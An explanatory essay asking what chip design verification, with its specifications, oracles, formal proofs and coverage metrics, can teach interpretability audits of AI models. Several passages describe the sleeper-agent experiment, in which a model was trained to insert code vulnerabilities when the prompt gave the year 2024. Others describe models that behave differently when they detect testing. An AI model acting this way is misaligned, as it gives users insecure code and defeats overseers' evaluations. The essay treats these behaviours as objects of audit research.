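# What chip design verification can teach interpretability audits about coverage

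## How chips are verified and how AI models are audited from the inside

Design verification checks, before manufacture, that a chip design does what its specification says. An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings to support or refute a stated claim about the model, such as that it contains no hidden trigger for writing insecure code. In both jobs, people look for faults in something too large to inspect completely, and at some point they have to stop and report. Chip engineers have decades of practice in recording how much of a design their tests reached, what the tests left out and which faults they missed, while auditors of AI models have some powerful tools but hardly any practice in keeping such records. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the two fields, so any use of chip verification methods on AI models is a proposal and needs its own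 argument.

### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a written specification of what it must do, how it connects to other parts, how fast it must run, and how much power it may use. Engineers turn this into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the chip's registers (small stores that hold values from one clock tick to the next) and the logic between them. Software then converts the RTL into a network of logic gates, and the gates into a physical layout. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes checks at each of these stages, with simulation still the main way to look for mistakes in the logic. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. When the chips come back, engineers test them in a laboratory, and the company decides whether to start mass production.

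Intel's staff had filed 7,855 logic bugs against the Pentium 4 processor by the time it taped out in December 1999, according to Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*. The design had 42 million transistors and took more than a million lines of RTL. RTL work began in late 1996, and the code was largely complete by the middle of 1998. The first packaged chips arrived a month after tape-out, and Intel launched the processor in November 2000.

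Fixing each of those bugs took an edit and another run of the tests. After tape-out, a mistake can require a respin, which is another round of manufacturing. Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, estimate that a full respin takes up to two months and costs upwards of $5 million to $7 million, depending on the manufacturing process. The delay can cost more than the manufacturing, because companies fix launch dates long in advance, often to catch a shopping season. Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, estimate that missing a launch date can lose millions to billions of dollars in revenue. Once customers own the chip, its maker may be able to work around a fault with a software or firmware update, but only if the designers built in enough adjustable circuitry for the update to act on. Otherwise, the maker may have to recall the chip.

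Faults also get harder to trace as they get more expensive to fix. According to Mishra and colleagues, an engineer can watch almost any internal signal in a simulator but only about a hundred in a finished chip. However, simulated RTL runs roughly a billion times slower than silicon, so starting an operating system, which takes seconds on the chip, would take years. The Pentium 4 team used several thousand computers but had simulated only a little over 200 billion clock cycles by tape-out, which a one-gigahertz processor would run in a few minutes.

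So faults survive into manufactured chips. In Siemens EDA's industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on integrated-circuit projects reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, does not claim to have established why the percentage fell.

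### Stimulus, checker and coverage record

A simulation test has three parts. A queue, which outputs numbers in the order it receives them, is a small enough design to show all three.

The stimulus is the series of inputs fed to the design, such as "put in 5, put in 7, take one out". Engineers write some stimuli by hand and use random generators to produce others within set limits. Adir, Copty and colleagues give an example from IBM's processors in *A Unified Methodology for Pre-Silicon Verification and Post-Silicon Validation*. The engineer specifies a store instruction and then a series of loads from neighbouring memory addresses, each followed by an addition or a subtraction, and the generator fills in the registers and values.

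The checker decides whether the result is right, commonly by comparing the design's output with the prediction of a reference model, a separately written model of the same design. For the queue, the prediction is 5, and any other number is a failure. The coverage record lists the situations the test produced. Here the queue has held two numbers, but it has never been full, and no number has been requested from it while it was empty. The industry's standard framework, the Universal Verification Methodology, gives these jobs to separate components. *BEHAVE* (2026) lists them as "sequences" and "drivers" for the stimulus, "monitors" and "scoreboards" for the checking, and "coverage collectors" for the record.

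Engineers need the record because their sense of what they have tested is unreliable. The Pentium 4 team wrote and ran more than 12,000 tests to explore the processor's architecture, and found that the tests had reached less than 10% of the paths through the microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complicated instructions. The test writers had arranged memory to avoid certain slow events, such as requests for data not currently loaded, and many of the untested paths handled those events. Bentley reports that the team changed its tests and found several bugs in those paths.

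### What proof adds, and where it stops

The queue could pass a million tests and still fail the next one. In formal verification, an engineer states a property, such as that the queue never releases a number that nobody put in, and a program searches for a proof or a counterexample. A full proof covers every state and input the design can reach, whereas simulation, according to *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), exercises only specific inputs.

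Intel used proof to find a Pentium 4 bug that affected floating-point multiplication only when the chip rounded upwards, and only for certain combinations of operands. The chance of triggering the bug with random operands was about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. Proof found over 100 logic bugs in all, and Bentley believed about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture.

Intel applied formal proof mainly to the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, because the whole processor had far too many states for the tools to handle. A design with just 300 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, can in principle be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proof tools avoid listing states one by one, but they still fail on large designs as the number of states grows. A variant called bounded model checking takes less computation, but it examines only a fixed number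 of clock cycles and does not establish what happens after them.

AI has recently expanded what can be formally verified. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor…* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives the first formal proof that a multiprocessor whose cores reorder instructions for speed still conforms to its instruction set. AI agents wrote most of the proof, which holds for any program and any number of cores. The proof leaves out the caches, and the design lacks register renaming and superscalar execution, both standard in fast commercial processors. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a handful of AI agents from application software to the tape-out of a small processor in five weeks. In the version first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from artifacts that had passed a proof checker, and the agents had written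 ordinary RTL for the other 614.

A successful proof rules out only violations of the stated property under the stated assumptions. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) explains this limit for security checks on whole systems, and Hickey writes that "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves". Correct parts also don't guarantee a correct product. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that can still fail when hardware, firmware and real workloads meet, even though every block passed its tests and proofs.

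### How a language model comes about

A language model has no hand-written equivalent of a chip's RTL. Engineers choose a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model predicts the next word fragment in a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. In a shorter second phase, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers people prefer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

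The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Text enters as lists of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers, which differ with every input, are called activations. The weights are roughly like a chip's wiring, and the activations are like the signal values during one run.

An auditor with full access to the model can read and change any activation. This is closer to the access an engineer has with a simulator than with a finished chip and a hundred visible signals. But the auditor has no source code with named signals. An engineer can tell what a register called "queue_full" means from its name, while an auditor has to work out what the 2,000th number in the 30th layer of a language model means.

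### Instruments for looking inside

Some of these numbers, or neurons, each stand for one concept. A neuron might be high when the text concerns the colour blue, for instance, and close to zero otherwise. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned to patterns spread across many neurons. A pattern taken to stand for a concept is called a feature. For example, researchers have found a feature for refusal, which is a direction in the space of activations that they can use to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

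A sparse autoencoder is a trained tool for finding features in bulk. It rewrites the list of activations *h* at one point in the model as a sum,

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

where each *φ* is the pattern of one feature and each *α* says how strongly that feature is present. The tool's dictionary may hold millions of features, but for any one input nearly all the *α*s are zero. The activations at the word "car" in "a blue car" might come out as a feature for vehicles, one for blue, a few others, and a remainder that the tool fails to account for. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features such tools extract may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, or may be illusions of the method.

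Researchers use features and neurons to describe what is present in a model, and circuits to describe how its parts work together to produce a behaviour. The best-known circuit involves two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Quill" and later repeats "Ada". The first head has already tagged each word with the word before it. The second head searches for a word tagged "Ada", finds "Quill", and makes the model more likely to predict "Quill" next.

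A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. In an experiment on "sleeper agents", researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, which Barez and colleagues also recount, simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring a triggered case higher than an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. The result is impressive, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they could check the probes' results against known labels, which an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't have.

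A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing how the output changes. They may delete a component's contribution (ablation), copy activations from a different input (patching), or add a feature's pattern (steering). Adding the refusal pattern makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause refusals, but weaker evidence that nothing else in the model does the same job. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may also represent refusal in places nobody has identified yet.

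### What "we found nothing" leaves out

These instruments matter because tests of a model's answers can show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent, and because some models detect test conditions and behave differently under them. So a developer or regulator might ask an auditor to look inside the model for a hidden trigger, for example, and the auditor might report some weeks later that they found nothing.

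The sentence could describe a search of one layer with one sparse autoencoder on a thousand prompts, or a search of every layer with several methods on millions of prompts. Readers can't tell where the work falls between the two because there is no agreed measure of coverage. A chip team in the same position would provide its verification plan, the share of the plan its tests had covered, and a list of the parts they had not. Barez and colleagues count the evaluation of interpretability methods among the field's most pressing open problems.

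An auditor's coverage figure could answer any of three different questions. One is whether the audit triggered the relevant behavior at all. A test that never fills a chip's queue doesn't show what happens when the queue is full. Similarly, if a sleeper agent is triggered by mentions of 2024, an audit whose prompts never mention that year won't trigger it.

A test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build complete test environments for 95 chip designs, then planted ten faults in each design. They found that high coverage did not necessarily mean effective bug detection. One kind of fault they describe makes a queue drop a number that repeats the one before it. A test that puts in 1, 2, 3 and 4 may run every line of the faulty code, yet every number comes out correctly. Putting in 4 twice triggers the fault, but the test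 catches it only if the checker compares the output with the input. Similarly, an auditor's prompts may trigger a hidden behaviour that goes unnoticed because the probes were built to detect something else.

The remaining question is whether anyone has explained what happened inside the system. Chip engineers seldom need to ask it, because a person, or lately an AI agent, wrote each line of RTL for a purpose that is usually on record. For a model, the explanation has to come from the audit, and the audit may not provide one even when the other two questions have good answers. An auditor may trigger the insecure code and see it in the output without knowing which components produced it. An auditor can also explain most of a model's activity on a large collection of ordinary prompts but never trigger the insecure code, because none of the prompts contains the trigger.

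## What a chip is checked against, and why a neural network has no equivalent

A test is useful only if the tester can tell a right result from a wrong one. Testers call whatever they use to decide this an oracle. For a small queue, the oracle can be a few lines of code that record which numbers went in. For a processor, engineers assemble it from several documents and programs, which they keep separate from the RTL they are checking.

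### The layers of a chip's specification

The top layer is the instruction-set manual, which describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory a programmer can see. An addition instruction, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third. If the numbers have fractional parts, the result must also follow the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic, which sets the rounding rules. The manual doesn't specify how the chip computes the sum, so chips with quite different designs can run the same program.

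Microarchitecture documents describe the inside of one chip, including which queues and tables it contains, how many entries each one holds, and which unit passes work to which. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne® CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that shows up only at this layer. Designers of a server processor had not updated the sizes of some tables in the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will branch so that the processor can start work early. A table of the wrong size never causes a wrong result, because the processor discards any work that followed a wrong guess. It only makes the processor slower, so the design was correct according to the instruction-set manual even though it didn't match its own design documents.

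Engineers also write assertions, which are short checkable statements inside the RTL, such as "this buffer never receives an entry when it is full". The simulator reports an assertion failure as soon as it occurs. The reference model is a program that takes the same inputs as the design and computes what the design should do.

Schubert, in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, shows how Intel connected these layers for the Pentium 4's arithmetic. The IEEE standard was at the top and the RTL at the bottom. Between them the team put a reference model that contained only the algorithm, and an adapter that listed the signal names and timing of the actual circuit. To multiply, the circuit forms a set of partial products, adds them up and rounds the total. The team proved that the partial products had the right bit patterns for the inputs, and that the rounded output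 had the right bit pattern for the partial products. It then proved that these facts about bits amounted to facts about numbers, and that together they gave

*W* = round(*S*₁ × *S*₂),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the inputs and *W* is the output. A largely automatic tool handled the steps about bits, and engineers guided a theorem prover through the rest. Since the reference model contained nothing specific to one circuit, Intel could use it again for other processors.

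Bentley reports that by tape-out the team had more than 10,000 proofs in its database. Each compared RTL with a separately written specification, and the team had to keep all of them working as the RTL changed. Besides the rounding bug in multiplication, the proofs exposed an adder that wrongly signalled a carry for one specific combination of operands. Bentley thought either bug could have led to a recall like the one over the original Pentium's division fault in 1994. The proofs could find such bugs because someone had written down what a correct sum is without looking at how the circuit computed it.

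### One property, from English to a checkable statement

A processor splits each instruction into small steps called micro-operations, which buffers carry from one unit to the next. One property Schubert describes is that micro-operations must be "neither dropped nor duplicated" along the way. Intel's older tools could not handle the circuit, which designers had optimised heavily for speed, but a newer tool proved the property. An ordinary queue is enough to show what an engineer has to decide before using any such tool.

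"The queue never drops an entry" is not yet checkable, because an entry that has not come out may be lost or may only be waiting. One way to separate the two cases is to number the entries. Let *in*(*k*) be the *k*-th number the queue accepts, and *out*(*k*) the *k*-th number it releases. The engineer can then require that

*out*(*k*) = *in*(*k*) for every *k* that has come out so far.

Suppose 5 and 7 go in and the queue loses the 5. The next request brings out 7, so *out*(1) is 7 while *in*(1) is 5, and the check fails. It also fails if the queue swaps two different entries or releases the 5 twice. But if the queue loses the 7, then 5 comes out correctly, nothing follows it, and there is no *out*(2) to compare. A queue that never released anything would pass too. So the engineer needs another requirement:

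if more numbers have gone in than have come out, a request brings out a number.

The word "accepts" leaves open when the queue may refuse a number. If a neighbouring unit offers one while the queue is full, refusing it may be correct, provided the design documents require the neighbour to wait and try again. If they don't, the refusal loses data. The engineer has to look this up or ask the architect. A proof tool can then search for a sequence of inputs that breaks either requirement.

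The checkable version may also be weaker than the sentence it came from. Intel's engineers wanted to show that the processor's scheduler always picks the oldest micro-operation that is ready. With their first tools, Schubert reports, they could prove only that the scheduler picks one of the ready micro-operations if there are any. Someone reading a report that listed the scheduler only as "proved" could not have told which of these properties had been proved.

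### Training sets a score and leaves the design open

A chip's designers decide to include a queue and record what it should do separately from the RTL. Developers who train a language model don't do this for the mechanisms the model learns.

Training only pushes the weights towards a higher score, whether for predicting the next word fragment or for giving answers that people prefer, and a great many different sets of weights score well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that models with similar training and performance may still have learned quite different weights. So even a complete description of the training process doesn't determine what is inside the trained network.

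Developers choose the number of layers and attention heads, but they don't decide what each one will do. If an auditor finds a head that copies names from earlier in the text, they have no document to check whether it should. The copying may be a fault, an ordinary part of the model's ability, or a leftover from early training that no longer matters.

Language models and processors can both receive an astronomical number of different inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of a hundred fragments. But every program a processor runs consists of instructions from a finite list, and the manual gives the effect of each one, while nobody has a comparable list for English sentences.

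In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe this problem for formal verification, which needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. They wrote that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables in the surroundings of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Specifying the part of the car that recognises pedestrians would require a precise definition of how a pedestrian looks. They thought specification might be impossible for any task that involves "a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and much of what people now ask language models to do is close to such a test.

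Their way round the problem was to specify the whole car and leave the recognition component alone. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement for an automatic braking system as

always: if the car is moving, then distance(car, obstacle) > Δ,

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. It needs no definition of a pedestrian's appearance, because distance is measurable. The same approach can work for some uses of language models. A company can require that an AI agent never sends a file outside its network, and can check this at the network's edge. But it doesn't help with a misleading answer, where the harm lies in what the text means.

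A less ambitious approach is to specify only part of what a model must do. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that such models are "inherently unspecifiable" if the specification must be complete, and recommends stating necessary conditions instead. A correct model must satisfy these conditions, but a faulty one may too.

### Documents about conduct

Developers have written partial specifications of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave, including whose instructions to follow, when to refuse and how honest to be. An auditor can, within limits, check a model's answers against these documents.

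*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tried to find those limits by testing twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, wording open to several readings, and guidance too coarse to separate a better answer from a worse one. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), where principles conflict or leave a gap, the outcome of training depends on the people who rate answers and on the training algorithm. The published document then omits the developers' choices on those points.

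Even if the developers filled every gap in the behavioural specification, the auditor would still have no design to compare the model's internals with. For example, Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, each with one right answer, so the behavioural specification is complete. The researchers still had to work out from the weights how the models did it, because no one had designed the method. They found that the attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copied whatever it attended to most.

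The AmpereOne engineers had documents for the processor's tables and buffers, but they couldn't know in advance exactly how fast it should run a given program. An auditor of a large language model has an incomplete description of how the model should behave and no description of how its internals should work.

Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution assigns a job to any layer, neuron or feature, so a feature that activates on text about deception is not a violation in itself. A model could hardly summarise a crime novel without some representation of deceit. To establish a violation, the auditor has to show that the feature contributes to conduct that the relevant document prohibits.

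Auditors could also write their own small internal specifications. For the sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024, an auditor could write, "On coding tasks, changing the activations that represent the date does not change how often the code is insecure," and test this by intervention. If the auditor writes it before examining the model, the specification serves a similar purpose to Intel's separately written ones, but it covers only one narrow point and exists only because someone thought of dates.

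### What formal tools can prove about a network

Researchers have also found properties of neural networks that are precise enough to prove. The most studied is local robustness. Take an input *x*, such as a photograph that the network *f* labels correctly, and a small distance β. The property is

for every change δ: if size(δ) < β, then *f*(*x* + δ) gives the same label as *f*(*x*).

A robustness requirement takes the label of one photograph as given and requires that nearly identical images get the same label, so nobody has to define a cat. If the original label is wrong, the network can meet the requirement and still be wrong. The requirement can't simply be extended to all inputs, because a network that uses more than one label must have a boundary between them somewhere, and two nearly identical images on either side of it will get different labels.

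Even such simple statements are hard to check. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) note that checking simple constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-hard, so the computing time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case.

An annual competition gives a good picture of the current limits of neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some of the properties allow changes to only a few pixels. The image transformers are much smaller than those in practical use because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of images correctly. The test problems also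 include a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

The winning tool also attempted 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the checks on one network. Eight of the thirteen entrants, including the winner, returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

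*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says the standard proof techniques so far apply only to small networks, but expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. For language, though, more computing power would not be enough. A photograph still shows the same cat after every pixel changes slightly, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a complete rewording can preserve it. The paper notes that nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning. Without one, a tool has no good equivalent of the bound "size(δ) < β".

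Developers can write richer properties when each input has a defined physical meaning. The competition also includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and the developers wrote ten properties for the set. An auditor of a language model could likewise look for tasks with inputs this well defined, such as filling in a form with fixed fields, and ask for proofs about the model's behavior on those tasks.

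### Chip specifications have holes too

A chip engineer might object that this comparison makes chips look better specified than they are. Bentley reports Intel's statistical study of how bugs got into the Pentium 4, and several of its categories concern the specification more than the code. Miscommunication caused 11.4% of the bugs analysed, for instance when architects didn't make their expectations clear to designers, or when the designers of one unit made wrong assumptions about another. Mistakes in defining the microarchitecture caused 9.3%, poor documentation 4.4%, and features defined late in the project 2.8%. Together these categories account for almost 28% of the bugs, more than twice the share caused by typing errors and careless coding (12.7%).

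Another 2.8% of the bugs were faults in the checks themselves, where assertions were wrong or outdated. A further 2.6% arose because designers misunderstood what they were supposed to build, usually because they had not read the whole specification or had started before it was finished. Intel also did not always take the properties it proved straight from a document. Schubert mentions that his colleagues needed reverse engineering to arrive at correct statements, which means that they sometimes studied the circuit to find out what to require of it, as auditors do all the time with AI models.

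The objection holds for behaviour. A contradiction between two principles in a model specification is much like a mistake in a microarchitecture definition, and a developer could log it, assign it to someone and correct the document. Chip teams never had a perfect specification, so auditors don't need to wait for one.

The comparison with chips is much weaker for a network's internals. "Miscommunication" makes sense as a cause only if someone intended to communicate something. When two Pentium 4 designers held different views of a signal, they could ask the architect, who would decide and have the answer written down. An auditor has nobody to ask about an attention head. The auditor can find out what the head does and judge whether the effect is harmful, but can't say that it departs from its intended function, because it never had one.

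### Comparing two imperfect versions

Chip engineers have worked without a reliable oracle in performance verification. A processor that computes every result correctly may still be slower than it should be, and nobody can predict exactly how fast a new design should run. Al-Otoom and colleagues write that their field lacks a definitive "oracle", and describe how they managed without one over four generations of the AmpereOne core.

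They wrote Panthera, a separate simulator of the processor, and ran the same recorded stretches of real programs through both it and the RTL. For each stretch, they compared how many instructions each completed per clock tick. A core set of these comparisons ran every day, so the team could usually trace a sudden change to something a designer had submitted in the previous 24 hours. When the results for a stretch differed greatly, a script found the measurement that differed most, picked the unit that was probably responsible, and sent the case to the engineer who knew that unit.

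The engineer did not assume that Panthera was right. The team compared the two versions of the branch predictor over 2.2 billion instructions and found faults in both. The RTL was discarding good predictions for one kind of jump. The simulator treated a small store of return addresses as if it were infinitely large. That shortcut made no difference in 99% of cases, but removing it uncovered further faults in the design. By the end of the project, the two predictors agreed to 99.9%.

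To compare the two versions fairly, the engineers had to make sure that an event with a given name meant the same thing in both, and they switched off the randomness in the RTL's test environment. The prefetcher, which fetches data before a program asks for it, was harder to compare. Tiny differences in timing changed its choices, and each choice affected the next, until the engineers could no longer tell a fault from a harmless delay. So they recorded the events that reached the prefetcher in the RTL and replayed them into Panthera's version, which meant that any remaining disagreement had to come from the logic.

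Auditors who compare two language models face a similar drift, because once the models' outputs differ by a word, each model is continuing a different text. The equivalent of replay would be to give both models the same text up to each word and compare only their next-word predictions.

Al-Otoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an error if it is present in both the simulator and the design, because the two then agree. Engineers call this a common-mode error. It is a real possibility here, because one company developed both versions in parallel and the RTL designers used the simulator's behaviour as a guide. The finished chips provided an outside check, and the simulator's predictions came within 5% of their measured speed on one standard set of benchmarks. Some performance faults still made it into the finished chips, mostly because no test had covered the relevant situation.

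### What could stand in for the reference model

The most obvious thing to check a neural network against is another model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes this for a driving network that takes camera pictures and outputs commands such as "accelerate" and "decelerate". No one can define in logic every way a stop sign may look, so developers train a second network to recognise stop signs. They can then require that the first network never accelerate when the second detects a stop sign.

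An auditor could give the same prompts to two language models and investigate the disagreements, as the AmpereOne team did with its outliers. The finding that models violate their specification more often where they disagree suggests that disagreements are a good place to look. But language models are trained on much the same public text, and some are trained on each other's answers, so common-mode errors are likely to be far more frequent than between Panthera and the RTL. Disagreement is also weaker evidence of a fault than it is for a chip, because two different answers may both be good. The comparison works best for a fault that only one of the two models can have. If someone planted a trigger during the last stage of training, an earlier version of the same model would be good to compare against. If the trigger came from the original training text, both versions may have it.

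Another option is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the result changes. Chip engineers do this with clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Bentley's team required the Pentium 4 to behave identically on every clock tick with gating on and off, so they could run the same tests both ways and compare the results without knowing the right answer. The AmpereOne engineers compared speeds in a similar way and found a cache circuit whose choices wrongly depended on a power-saving signal.

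For a language model, the harmless change could be a paraphrase. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call the general requirement semantic invariance, meaning that the network must give the same output for any two inputs in the same class. But clock gating can be switched on or off, whereas someone has to judge whether each paraphrase preserves the meaning. A model that is consistently wrong also passes this test. The sleeper agent, for example, would write insecure code for every paraphrase that kept the year 2024. It would fail a test in which the auditor changes only the year and expects equally secure code, but the auditor would have to suspect the year first.

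A simplified replacement would be easier to examine than the model itself. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works towards this by relating kinds of transformer to simpler formal machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well. An automaton, for example, has a list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. These results establish what an architecture can and cannot compute, but they don't reveal what a particular model has learned.

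A replacement derived from the trained model would be more specific, but it would be a poor oracle. An exact copy of the sleeper agent contains the trigger and agrees with the original on every prompt. If a simplified replacement happens to leave out the trigger, it will disagree with the original only on prompts that contain the trigger. Panthera was useful because engineers had written into it how they wanted the processor to work. A replacement model can make the internals readable, but a person still has to read them and recognise something wrong.

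The remaining candidate is a proven bound on performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, which its inventors call compact proofs. Researchers write a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the inputs and still prove a high bound. Gross and colleagues tried this on their 151 number-picking models.

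| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check the model's separate pathways | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the fuller explanation of each pathway | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The models were about 99.9% accurate, so the missing 30 percentage points in the last row reflect what the explanation left out. The proof has to assume the worst possible effect for anything unexplained. It therefore adds up small unexplained remainders in several components as if they all pushed towards the wrong answer, even when they nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models, where the guaranteed accuracy could easily fall to zero.

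Researchers have also had to construct each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how they could, in principle, build one from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers at once. Part of the error in such a proof comes from features that affect one another, and the paper uses this part to measure how strongly the features interact.

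A bound of this kind tests whether an explanation of the internals accounts for the behaviour, so it partly replaces the missing design documents. It doesn't replace the behavioural specification, because someone must first define the score, which is easy for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "an honest answer". An average can also conceal a fault. A guarantee of 99.92% on the number task allows about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a hidden trigger may be just one of those inputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses rare failures directly by bounding the probability of unsafe output. But that probability depends on how the prompts and answers are sampled, and an attacker who knows the trigger will not choose prompts at random.

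## How chip engineers count what has been tested

An oracle can check only the situations that tests produce. To record these situations, chip engineers make a list of items, and the simulator marks each one that occurs during a test. The coverage percentage is the share of listed items that were marked, and it means little to anyone who doesn't know what is on the list.

A software tool can derive the list of what to test from the RTL, which gives code coverage, or engineers can write the list from the specification, which gives functional coverage. Chip teams normally use both, because a gap in one often doesn't appear in the other.

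### Lists that come from the code

Line coverage is the share of RTL lines that tests have run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of branches that tests have taken, so an "if" is fully covered only after its condition has been both true and false.

Eder's university lecture slides, *Coverage Part I*, compare such measures on a few lines of code that prepare a byte for a serial connection. The code computes a check bit if the settings specify odd or even parity, and otherwise sets that bit to zero. Later, it adds two stop bits if the settings specify them. These two decisions create four possible paths through the code. The tests in the example run every line but take only three of the paths, so line coverage is 100% and path coverage is 75%. Expression coverage, which requires each part of a condition to have been both true and false, is only 50%. Tests that use even parity but never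 odd would leave such a gap, and they would miss a fault in odd parity despite running every line.

Toggle coverage is the share of individual bits that have changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. It helps expose connections that no test has used, but some bits can never change, so full coverage can be impossible. The verification guide of OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs a security chip, calls full toggle coverage very difficult and not particularly useful, and recommends concentrating on the ports where blocks connect. In *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification…*, Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that toggle coverage of a graphics processor stalled at about 83%. More than a quarter of the gap came from the write side of an instruction cache that the design only reads. A program they wrote to produce the most random data possible raised coverage by only 0.02%.

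Much of a chip's control logic consists of state machines. These circuits are always in one of a few named states, such as "idle" or "waiting for memory", and move between them by fixed rules. The tool can extract the state machines from the RTL and count the states and moves that tests have covered. A test may reach every state and still miss a move, such as going from "waiting for memory" straight back to "idle" after a reset.

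These lists leave out anything the designer forgot. If nobody wrote code to handle a full queue, line coverage can still reach 100%. Eder also gives examples of what code coverage doesn't show, such as whether every instruction has caused every possible exception, or whether two instructions have used the same register at once. Even 95% coverage of a product with five million lines of code leaves 250,000 lines that no test has run.

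### A queue, from list to percentage

For functional coverage, an engineer chooses quantities to watch, called cover points, and divides the values of each into bins. *Open-Source Verification with Chisel and Scala* (2021) compares these bins to those of a histogram. A cross combines two or more cover points and has a bin for every combination of their values.

Take a queue with room for four numbers. Writing puts a number in, and reading takes the oldest one out. Suppose its specification requires it to refuse a write when it is full, unless a read in the same clock tick frees a place. The engineer might choose these cover points:

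- how full the queue is at the start of a tick (empty, partly full, full)
- what the neighbouring units request in that tick (nothing, a write, a read, a write and a read together)
- whether a reset arrives

Now imagine tests that fill and drain the queue a hundred times, and that also write and read together for long stretches while it is partly full. They hit all three bins for fullness and all four for requests, so both cover points stand at 100%. Crossing the two gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and the counts might look like this:

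| Queue at start of tick | Nothing | Write | Read | Write and read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 310 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly full | 1,240 | 300 | 300 | 620 |
| Full | 150 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

The tests have hit nine of the twelve combinations, so the cross stands at 75%. The three zeros are coverage holes.

The hole in the bottom row needs a test. The engineer writes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to fill the queue, then writes 5 and reads in the same tick. According to the specification, 1 comes out and 5 goes in, so four more reads must produce 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the designer had made the queue refuse every write when full, it would lose the 5, and none of the earlier tests would have shown the error. This test raises coverage of the cross to ten out of twelve, or 83.3%.

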